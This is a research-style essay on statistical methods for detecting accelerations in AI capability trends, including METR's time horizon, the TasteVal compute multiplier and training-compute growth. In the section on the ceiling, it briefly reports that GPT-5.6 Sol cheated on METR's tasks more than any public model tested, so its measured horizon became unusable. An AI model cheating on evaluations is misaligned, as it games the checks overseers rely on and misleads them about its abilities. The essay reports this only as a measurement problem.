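| What changed | Slope of A | Slope of B | Slope of A − 2.5 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Faster compute growth | 7 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
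| The same, plus a method that adds 1 to A | 8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus a method that adds 1 to A and 0.4 to B | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus a method that adds 1 to both | 8 | 3.6 | −1 |

The weighted difference isolates the new method's effect only if the method does not affect B. If the method raises both indices in the same proportion as compute does, the adjustment removes its effect, and if it raises B by more than that proportion, a real acceleration looks like a slowdown. This is a serious concern with AI indices because two indices of general capability mostly cover the same models, so a training method that improves one will probably improve the other.

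Econometricians call series co-breaking when each has a break but some weighted combination of them has none. Hendry and Massmann (2007), in *Co-breaking*, surveyed research on the idea and argued that it matters for policy analysis. Carrion-i-Silvestre and Kim (2018), in *Quasi-Likelihood Ratio Tests for Cointegration, Cobreaking, and Cotrending*, distinguish it from co-trending, where the combination has no trend. A and B are co-breaking but not co-trending, because A − 2.5 × B still rises by half a point a year.

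With two series and a single break date, some pair of weights will always cancel the break, whatever caused it. If A's slope changes by 1.5 and B's by 0.6, subtracting 2.5 times B from A removes the break even if the changes were unrelated. Co-breaking between two series is therefore evidence of a shared driver only if the same weights also cancel a second break, or if they match loadings that the analyst estimated from other data.

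Carrion-i-Silvestre and Kim add that if each series also contains a random walk, the combination has to cancel the permanent shocks from those random walks too. Otherwise, even with the breaks gone, the gap between the series will drift and one will not be a reliable guide to the other.

### Breaks on the same date

Economists are familiar with shocks that affect many series at once. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* gives the examples of a debt crisis that affects every company's share returns and an oil shock that affects every country's output.

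*Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) works out how precisely one can date a shared break. In its theory, the confidence interval for the date narrows as more series share the break, but not as more years of data are added. Intuitively, observations far from a break do little to locate it, while each new series adds observations close to it. The gain is smaller if the series have the same errors, as two AI indices built from the same benchmark results might.

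That method assumes that all the series break on the same date. Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, test this assumption by comparing how well a model fits when the series must share a break date with how well it fits when each has its own. If separate dates fit much better, the analyst rejects a common break.

Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, extended this to trends whose slope changes without a jump in level. They applied it to the climate, with radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences) as the driver and temperature as the outcome. Any two series that both rise will be correlated, so a shared trend is weak evidence of a connection. Kim and colleagues argue that shared changes in slope are much stronger evidence.

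With two natural oscillations filtered out of the temperature data, both forcing and temperature began rising faster around 1960 and more slowly in the early 1990s, and the test did not reject common break dates. In the unfiltered data, the estimated dates for temperature were scattered, but a bootstrap version of the test still did not reject common dates, because there was too much noise for it to tell different dates apart. The closer agreement between the estimated dates after filtering is therefore better evidence of common breaks than the test's failure to reject them.

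A clear break in the driver can also help an analyst find a faint one in the outcome. Tests on temperature alone had given mixed results about the slowdown in warming. Tests that paired each temperature series with total forcing rejected steady warming, at the 10% level, in 8 of 11 series covering 1963 to 2014. These results went against the widely held view that the slowdown was only natural variability.

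When several series change at the same time, as the two AI indices did when they sped up in 2024, the shared date does not show what they have in common. Kim and colleagues relied on physics to say that forcing drives temperature, but theories of what drives AI capability are much less settled.

### Estimating a driver that nobody has measured

State-space models treat a series as noisy readings of something hidden. In a common version, the hidden level rises each period by the current slope plus a shock, and the slope can receive shocks of its own. An algorithm called the Kalman filter forecasts the next reading and divides the forecast error among the possible sources. Noise affects only one reading, a shock to the level shifts all later readings, and a shock to the slope has an effect that grows each period. The split depends on how large the noise and each kind of shock usually are, which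 is hard to estimate from a dozen AI models.

With a single series, the filter can't tell a shared driver from the series' own trend, so analysts fit many series at once. In the dynamic factor model, as Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, set it out, one equation gives the series in terms of the hidden drivers, or factors, and another gives the factors in terms of their own past:

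$$X_t = \Lambda f_t + e_t, \qquad f_t = \Phi f_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

$X_t$ holds all the series at time $t$, $\Lambda$ holds their loadings, and $\eta_t$ is the shock to the factors. The full model allows more than one lag. Analysts often estimate the factors by principal components, which are the weighted averages of the series that account for most of their joint movement. *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (Bai and Ng, 2002) gives criteria for choosing the number of factors, and these select the right number when there are enough series and dates.

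Since nobody observes the factors, their scale is arbitrary. Doubling a factor and halving every loading on it gives the same data. Analysts therefore fix the scale, usually by setting each factor's variance to 1. If the driver starts to move twice as much, a model that holds its variance at 1 can fit the change only by doubling every loading. The usual tests will then indicate that the series respond differently to the driver, when the driver itself has changed.

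Koo and colleagues separate the two by splitting the new loadings into a part that the old ones can reproduce and a remainder:

$$\Lambda_2 = \Lambda_1 Z + W$$

With one factor, $Z$ is a single number that multiplies every old loading, and they attribute it to the driver. They attribute the remainder $W$, which has a different pattern across the series, to the loadings.

Suppose three AI indices gain 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points a year from compute. If those gains become 4, 2.4 and 0.8, each has grown by 60%, so $Z$ is 1.6 and $W$ is zero. Either faster compute growth or all three indices becoming 60% more responsive to compute would produce this result, and the data can't distinguish the two. If only the first index changes, from 2.5 to 4, then $W$ is no longer zero. But $Z$ is 1.43, so the method still shows a 43% rise in the driver that never happened. With only three series, the odd one dominates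 $Z$, though it would hardly affect $Z$ among a hundred.

An unnoticed break in the loadings also raises the estimated number of factors. Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, showed that one such break generally doubles the estimate, because the periods before and after the break each need their own set of factors. With $k$ breaks and $r$ true factors, the selection criteria would give $(k+1)r$. The estimate does not rise if all the loadings change in proportion, because the old factor still fits once it is rescaled. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) extends this distinction to series with several breaks, calling the proportional type "rotational" and the other "singular".

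To test for a break, Breitung and Eickmeier estimate the factors, treat them as known, and run a Chow-type test on each series' loadings. They applied this to the Great Moderation, the drop in the volatility of the US economy in the mid-1980s. Economists disagreed about whether it reflected smaller shocks or a change in how the economy worked. Breitung and Eickmeier found significant breaks in the loadings, which they linked to monetary policy, inventory management and financial integration. Koo and colleagues later applied their own method to 124 US series. They also found breaks in the loadings, but estimated that the total variance of the common factors had fallen by more than 60%, which accounted for much of what had looked like changed relationships.

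AI researchers rarely have data like this. Few frontier models exist, and developers seldom run old models on new benchmarks, so the table of scores has large gaps. An index such as the ECI fits a single factor to this table. That factor summarizes general capability, so it is a possible driver of narrower skills.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn used the ECI in this way to examine a break in TasteVal, their test of skill at designing experiments. In each of its eight machine-learning tasks, the model being tested proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline. Using the same coding agent in every run removes one common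 driver, since newer models can't score higher just by writing better code.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. It compares two runs at the final score of the weaker one. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model had passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Averaging over runs and tasks gives one figure per model. (Very weak models can't be compared with the expert directly, so the scale runs through GPT-4 as an intermediate reference, and through Claude Opus 5.0 at the top end.)

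The trend covers 17 frontier models. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate exponential trends before and after each release date that had at least three models on either side. The largest Chow F-statistic, 26.5, came at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated series without a break gave a value that high. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. The earlier figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2.

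The break could reflect a speed-up in all AI skills at the end of 2025, not just in this one. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the date on the horizontal axis with each model's ECI score. The break remained at the same model (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it.

The ECI of these models rose by 15.7 points in 14.0 months before the break, or about 13 points a year, and by 4.6 points in 3.0 months after it, or about 18 points a year. ECI therefore rose about 1.4 times as fast after the break, while the multiplier grew 4.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, faster growth in general capability explains only about a fifth of the acceleration. The rest is a larger gain in the multiplier per ECI point.

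This is good evidence against the simplest common-driver explanation, in which growth in general capability sped up and the multiplier depends on that capability in a fixed way. Other drivers could still be responsible if they affect experiment design more than they affect the ECI. Inference compute is an obvious candidate, because the model's own reasoning doesn't count towards the 40 hours. Opus 5.0's multiplier more than doubled, from 0.58 at its low reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. GPT-4 had no such setting, while the newest models ran at their maximum. Developers may also have begun to train models on research tasks, which would be a real but narrow change.

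An apparent speed-up could also come from the ECI itself. If its benchmarks have become too easy to capture all of the recent gains, each ECI point now represents more progress than before, and everything plotted against it will seem to speed up.

Changing the horizontal axis doesn't test the vertical one either. Jaffe and Sherburn also computed a performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly the model reached them. A value of 1 again means that the model matches the best human.

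| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the test found no significant break (p = 0.12). The multiplier is almost a control series because it comes from the same models and runs. Any driver that simply made the models better at these tasks should have raised both measures.

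The table suggests why only one of them bends sharply. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, final scores rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 4-fold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, final scores rose by only 13%, but the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Late in a run, people tend to spend many hours on small gains, so a model that is slightly better than the expert can pass the expert's final score much sooner. Steady improvement could then produce an accelerating compute multiplier as models approach human level. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the individual figures are uncertain and a p-value of 0.12 from 17 models doesn't rule out a break in final scores.

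The compute multiplier, including its bend, is still the right measure of how much computing time an AI researcher would save. It is less clear that the trend after the bend will continue as a steady 3-month doubling, and forecasts are sensitive to this. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of one doubling per 4.6 ECI points into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the new rate holds throughout the forecast.

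## METR's time horizon and the faster pace since 2024

Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, METR's time horizon turns test results into a number that can keep doubling, so its trend depends on METR's conversion method as well as the models' ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On METR's revised test, it has doubled about every three months since 2024.

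### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates.

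AI agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve for the probability of success $p$ on a task that takes a human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t = h$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the curve gives 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against release date for the record-setting models and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

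A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks close to its horizon (90 minutes to 3 hours), always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Swapping a few tasks can therefore move a model's horizon even if the model hasn't changed.

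### The old and revised tests

Kwa and colleagues evaluated 13 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. They noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but they had only about six models from that period. When they left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR has human times for only 5 of those. The doubling times in days were:

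| Models released | Old suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the top right figure uses their old results.)

The pace since 2024 is 1.8 times the average since 2019 on the old suite and 2.2 times on the revised suite. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the speedup comes from the change of suite, and the rest was already visible on the old suite. This split is rough because METR ran fewer models on the revised suite. Both ratios also understate the change at any break in 2024, because the average since 2019 includes the fast years.

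The revision steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. These are the estimates, in minutes, for some models that METR ran on both suites:

| Model | Old suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
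| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's revision of its task suite shortens the implied doubling time between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 172 days to 151. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, it shortens the doubling time from 159 days to 109. The effect of the revision therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the revised suite therefore measures a slightly different trend.

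METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this had little effect on the results. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

### Dating the change

One online reanalysis of METR's record models, going back to 2019, compared a straight line through the log horizons with a line that has one kink. BIC preferred the kink. As the twelve-model example showed, BIC accepts breaks easily in short series, so this is weak evidence on its own. The analyst then refitted the model a few thousand times, leaving out a random 20% of the points each time, and recorded the break date:

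| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break date | 2023.00 | 2024.14 | 2024.31 | 2024.35 | 2024.36 |

The median hinge date is in late April 2024. A critic who had long worked with such models had objected that the hinge date can shift easily, especially when the slopes on either side are similar, and had expected it to vary by several months. The analyst was surprised that the dates cluster so tightly at the upper end.

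The table probably makes the break date look more certain than it is. Nearly half of the estimates fall in the three weeks before the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. METR's record series has no model in the six months before that release, so a break date in that gap depends on where two fitted lines cross. The subsets also overlap a lot. For a well-behaved statistic, the standard error is about twice the spread across subsets that each keep 80% of the data, and break dates are less well-behaved than most statistics. Epoch AI's analysis, which started in 2023, put the change in October 2024. The first reasoning models were released between the two dates, so neither date can support an argument about the cause.

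The evidence that the pace rose is stronger than the evidence that it rose abruptly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several curves to METR's task results, using a single model for both the horizons and their trend. The curves predicted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### What a doubling means at different lengths

The speed-up could also come from the scale METR uses to measure difficulty. Its method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.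 Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed this flat region in 2024, just when the trend seemed to speed up. If their underlying ability had grown steadily, their horizons would have risen quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then grown at the earlier pace again.

Growth in METR's time horizon estimates did not slow much after February 2025. The estimate rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a twelvefold increase in a little over nine months. The next twelvefold increase, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, took a little over eleven months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the doubling time over that period would be about five months, still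 shorter than seven. The flat region may have exaggerated the start of the acceleration and shifted its date, but it can't easily explain why the fast pace continued.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Many doubts about METR's human times concern errors of this kind. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. One of its conventions, for example, is to leave out failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

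ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

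Errors that affect only the newest models are more serious for a break test, because they change the slope at the end of the trend line. Alexander Barry described several in a note for METR (2026). METR's fitting method had included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow, and when METR removed it in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The doubling times for Time Horizon 1.1 above predate this correction, which would lengthen them only slightly, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling.

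Barry then tried other reasonable analyses. Most of them lowered the recent estimates, and Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then, was the most sensitive:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Same steepness $\beta$ for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
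| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows a seemingly paradoxical result: giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. This happens because one logistic curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without these failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

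The longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates because the estimates are noisy. Barry's correction for this is very uncertain, and the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

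The lowest estimate in the table is 1.2 doublings below the highest. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is about three and a half months of progress. An error of that size would hardly change a trend that starts in 2019, but it could create or hide a change of pace within a single year.

### The ceiling

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models advanced during 2025.

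The harder tasks ran out above that range. In February METR (2026) described even the revised suite as nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one because the suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether this latest acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

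In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Barry notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos, which was notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April. A break test that treated 16 hours as the exact value for the April release would probably underestimate recent progress.

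A saturated suite is also more sensitive to how METR handles cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. R&D World lists three results for Sol's horizon: 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) with them left out. METR considers none of the three robust. The first two differ by 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, METR's usual rule would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, so a chart that used only that rule would show progress stalling.

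These problems affect the 2024 speed-up much less than they affect any change in 2026, because the models that established the faster trend in 2024 and early 2025 had horizons of minutes to about an hour, well below the ceiling.

### A rival reading with two S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as continued doubling. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Such a curve grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and levels off. They estimated that the inflection point was on 6 June 2025.

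They also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for base ability and one for the gains from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the curve for base ability, and $r$ is the curve for reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. The inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, base ability was levelling off while reasoning, a new technique, kept the total rising, so there was no lasting change of slope in 2024. It implies that growth will slow once reasoning levels off too, unless another breakthrough follows.

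As evidence, Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error against the measured horizons of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. The errors are calculated in minutes, so a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts more than six times as much as predicting double the true horizon for GPT-4. This puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage, because METR fits it to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable.

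They also tried replacing both S-curves with exponentials. That version can reproduce METR's exponential almost exactly when its reasoning term is close to zero, yet its error was 2,875. Differences in how they fitted the curves therefore seem to explain much of the ranking.

METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and they want to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than make a firm one.

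The single S-curve has failed a partial check against later results. An S-curve's value at its inflection point is half its ceiling. METR's old suite gave horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite in December, before Ge and colleagues published, though the interval was wide enough to include 200. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the revised suite, so the ceiling there would be roughly 5 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and the whole interval for Mythos lies above it.

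There has been less time to test the two-curve model. In that model, base ability is already close to its limit, so horizons could at most roughly double after June 2026. At the pace since 2024, they would complete that doubling by September.

In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress remains fast but is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau on tasks that a computer can check, although five months is a short time in which to detect one. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff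 found none of the evaluations useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend is misleading even where it continues. OpenAI has published data on the length of real internal tasks that its models complete with 80% success. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company often lacks both. OpenAI's figures are therefore evidence that METR's pace doesn't carry over to everyday research, and weaker evidence that METR's own series has flattened.

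## Compute growth as a driver of the time horizon

If more compute makes the time horizon longer, faster compute growth could have caused the 2024 speed-up. Checking this requires knowing how fast training compute grew, which researchers have disagreed about since 2018.

### The driver's own breaks

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and identified a break at 2012, before which compute had doubled about every two years.

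The trend then seemed to stop. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold. A 2021 reanalysis put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at over two years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compared with the 15 OpenAI had used. They found that compute doubled every 21.3 months up to 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. They also separated out a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months from a much higher starting point. Mixing this group with the other models makes growth look very fast while the large models are first appearing, and slow after that.

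However, Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and say they are not confident in the distinction. Fitting a single line to all their models from 2012 to 2017 gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so their disagreement with OpenAI came mainly from the choice of years and groups.

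Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. These are its growth factors per year:

| Models | One line | After the break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1 | no clear break | – |
| Ten largest at each date, since 2010 | 5.3 | 3.3 | January 2018 |
| The same, without two AlphaGo models | 5.3 | 4.2 | January 2018 |
| Ten largest language models, since 2017 | 10.0 | 5.0 | June 2020 |

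Two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are enough to lower the recent growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3. The language models grew tenfold a year because they started small, and their growth slowed once they had caught up with the largest models of any kind.

According to the latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold a year.

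### Extrapolating on compute instead of time

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend if this growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is training compute. $A$ measures the quality of the algorithms, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling training compute. $E$ is the compute developers use for experiments to find better algorithms. A larger $\lambda$ means experiments improve algorithms more, and a larger $\beta$ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

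If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate $g$, and that $F$ is a power law with exponent $\gamma$. The result is

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. In the common-driver equation, this would mean that the horizon has no trend independent of compute growth, because compute is needed to develop algorithms as well as to train models.

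The model leaves out researchers, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human labour changes the forecast only a little. With plausible values, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation assumes that staff numbers keep growing at their recent rate, so it doesn't cover AI systems doing the research.

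Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, and converted it into FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, both compute and the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose in roughly straight lines with almost the same slope. A shared trend is weak evidence that one quantity drives the other.

A better test holds the algorithms fixed. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Within the families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope of about 0.45 accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. At that slope, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. But Whitfill and colleagues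 inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

The forecast of when models will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability, for example, depends on how compute grows. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which is 73 times GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025.

- **On time alone.** A 73-fold rise takes 6.2 doublings. At seven months each, that is 43 months, so the milestone arrives in early 2029.
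- **On compute.** The two series grew at about the same rate, so the horizon rises 73-fold when compute does. Suppose compute keeps doubling every seven months until the end of 2027. It will then have risen 17-fold and need to rise another 4.2-fold. If it grows by only 30% a year from then on, that takes five and a half years, and the milestone arrives in mid-2033.

The second path is simplified and reproduces the published result. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and found that the milestone moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and more of its growth toward the milestone falls in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models hint, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon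 would arrive seven years late instead of two.

METR's time horizon has doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the same suite. Extrapolating that pace on time alone would bring the one-month milestone forward to mid-2027. Choosing between the old slope and the new one therefore affects the forecast about as much as choosing between time and compute.

### Compute growth did not speed up enough

The model's derivation starts from the observation that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. If the horizon's growth sped up in 2024 and compute growth did not, the proportional rule fails for the period that forecasters care about most.

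On METR's old suite, the horizon has grown 1.8 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Under the proportional rule, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about 18-fold a year ($5^{1.8}$). Compute actually grew only about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which came out 28 months apart. Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

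Wider measures of compute don't show the required acceleration either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge could have affected the time horizon about a year later by making more experiments possible. That might explain part of a faster pace in 2024, but not why it lasted into 2026.

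Developers rarely publish their training compute, so estimates for recent models are rough. A mild acceleration could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a rise to 18-fold would have been noticeable even in rough estimates.

The remaining explanation within the model is $A$, which covers everything that lengthens the horizon at a given level of training compute. With a slope of 0.45 and fivefold compute growth, the pace since 2019 implies that $A$ grew about 3.4-fold a year, while the pace since 2024 implies about 33-fold a year. General algorithmic progress could hardly have sped up that much in a year or two, so two narrower explanations are more plausible.

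### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then improve it with further training that now includes a lot of reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that reinforcement learning started with so little compute that developers could increase that amount 10- or even 100-fold before doubling the total compute used for training.

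If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute raise the total from 101 to 200. A third raises it to 1,100. The first two increases would barely show in a chart of total training compute, even if they greatly lengthened the time horizon. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

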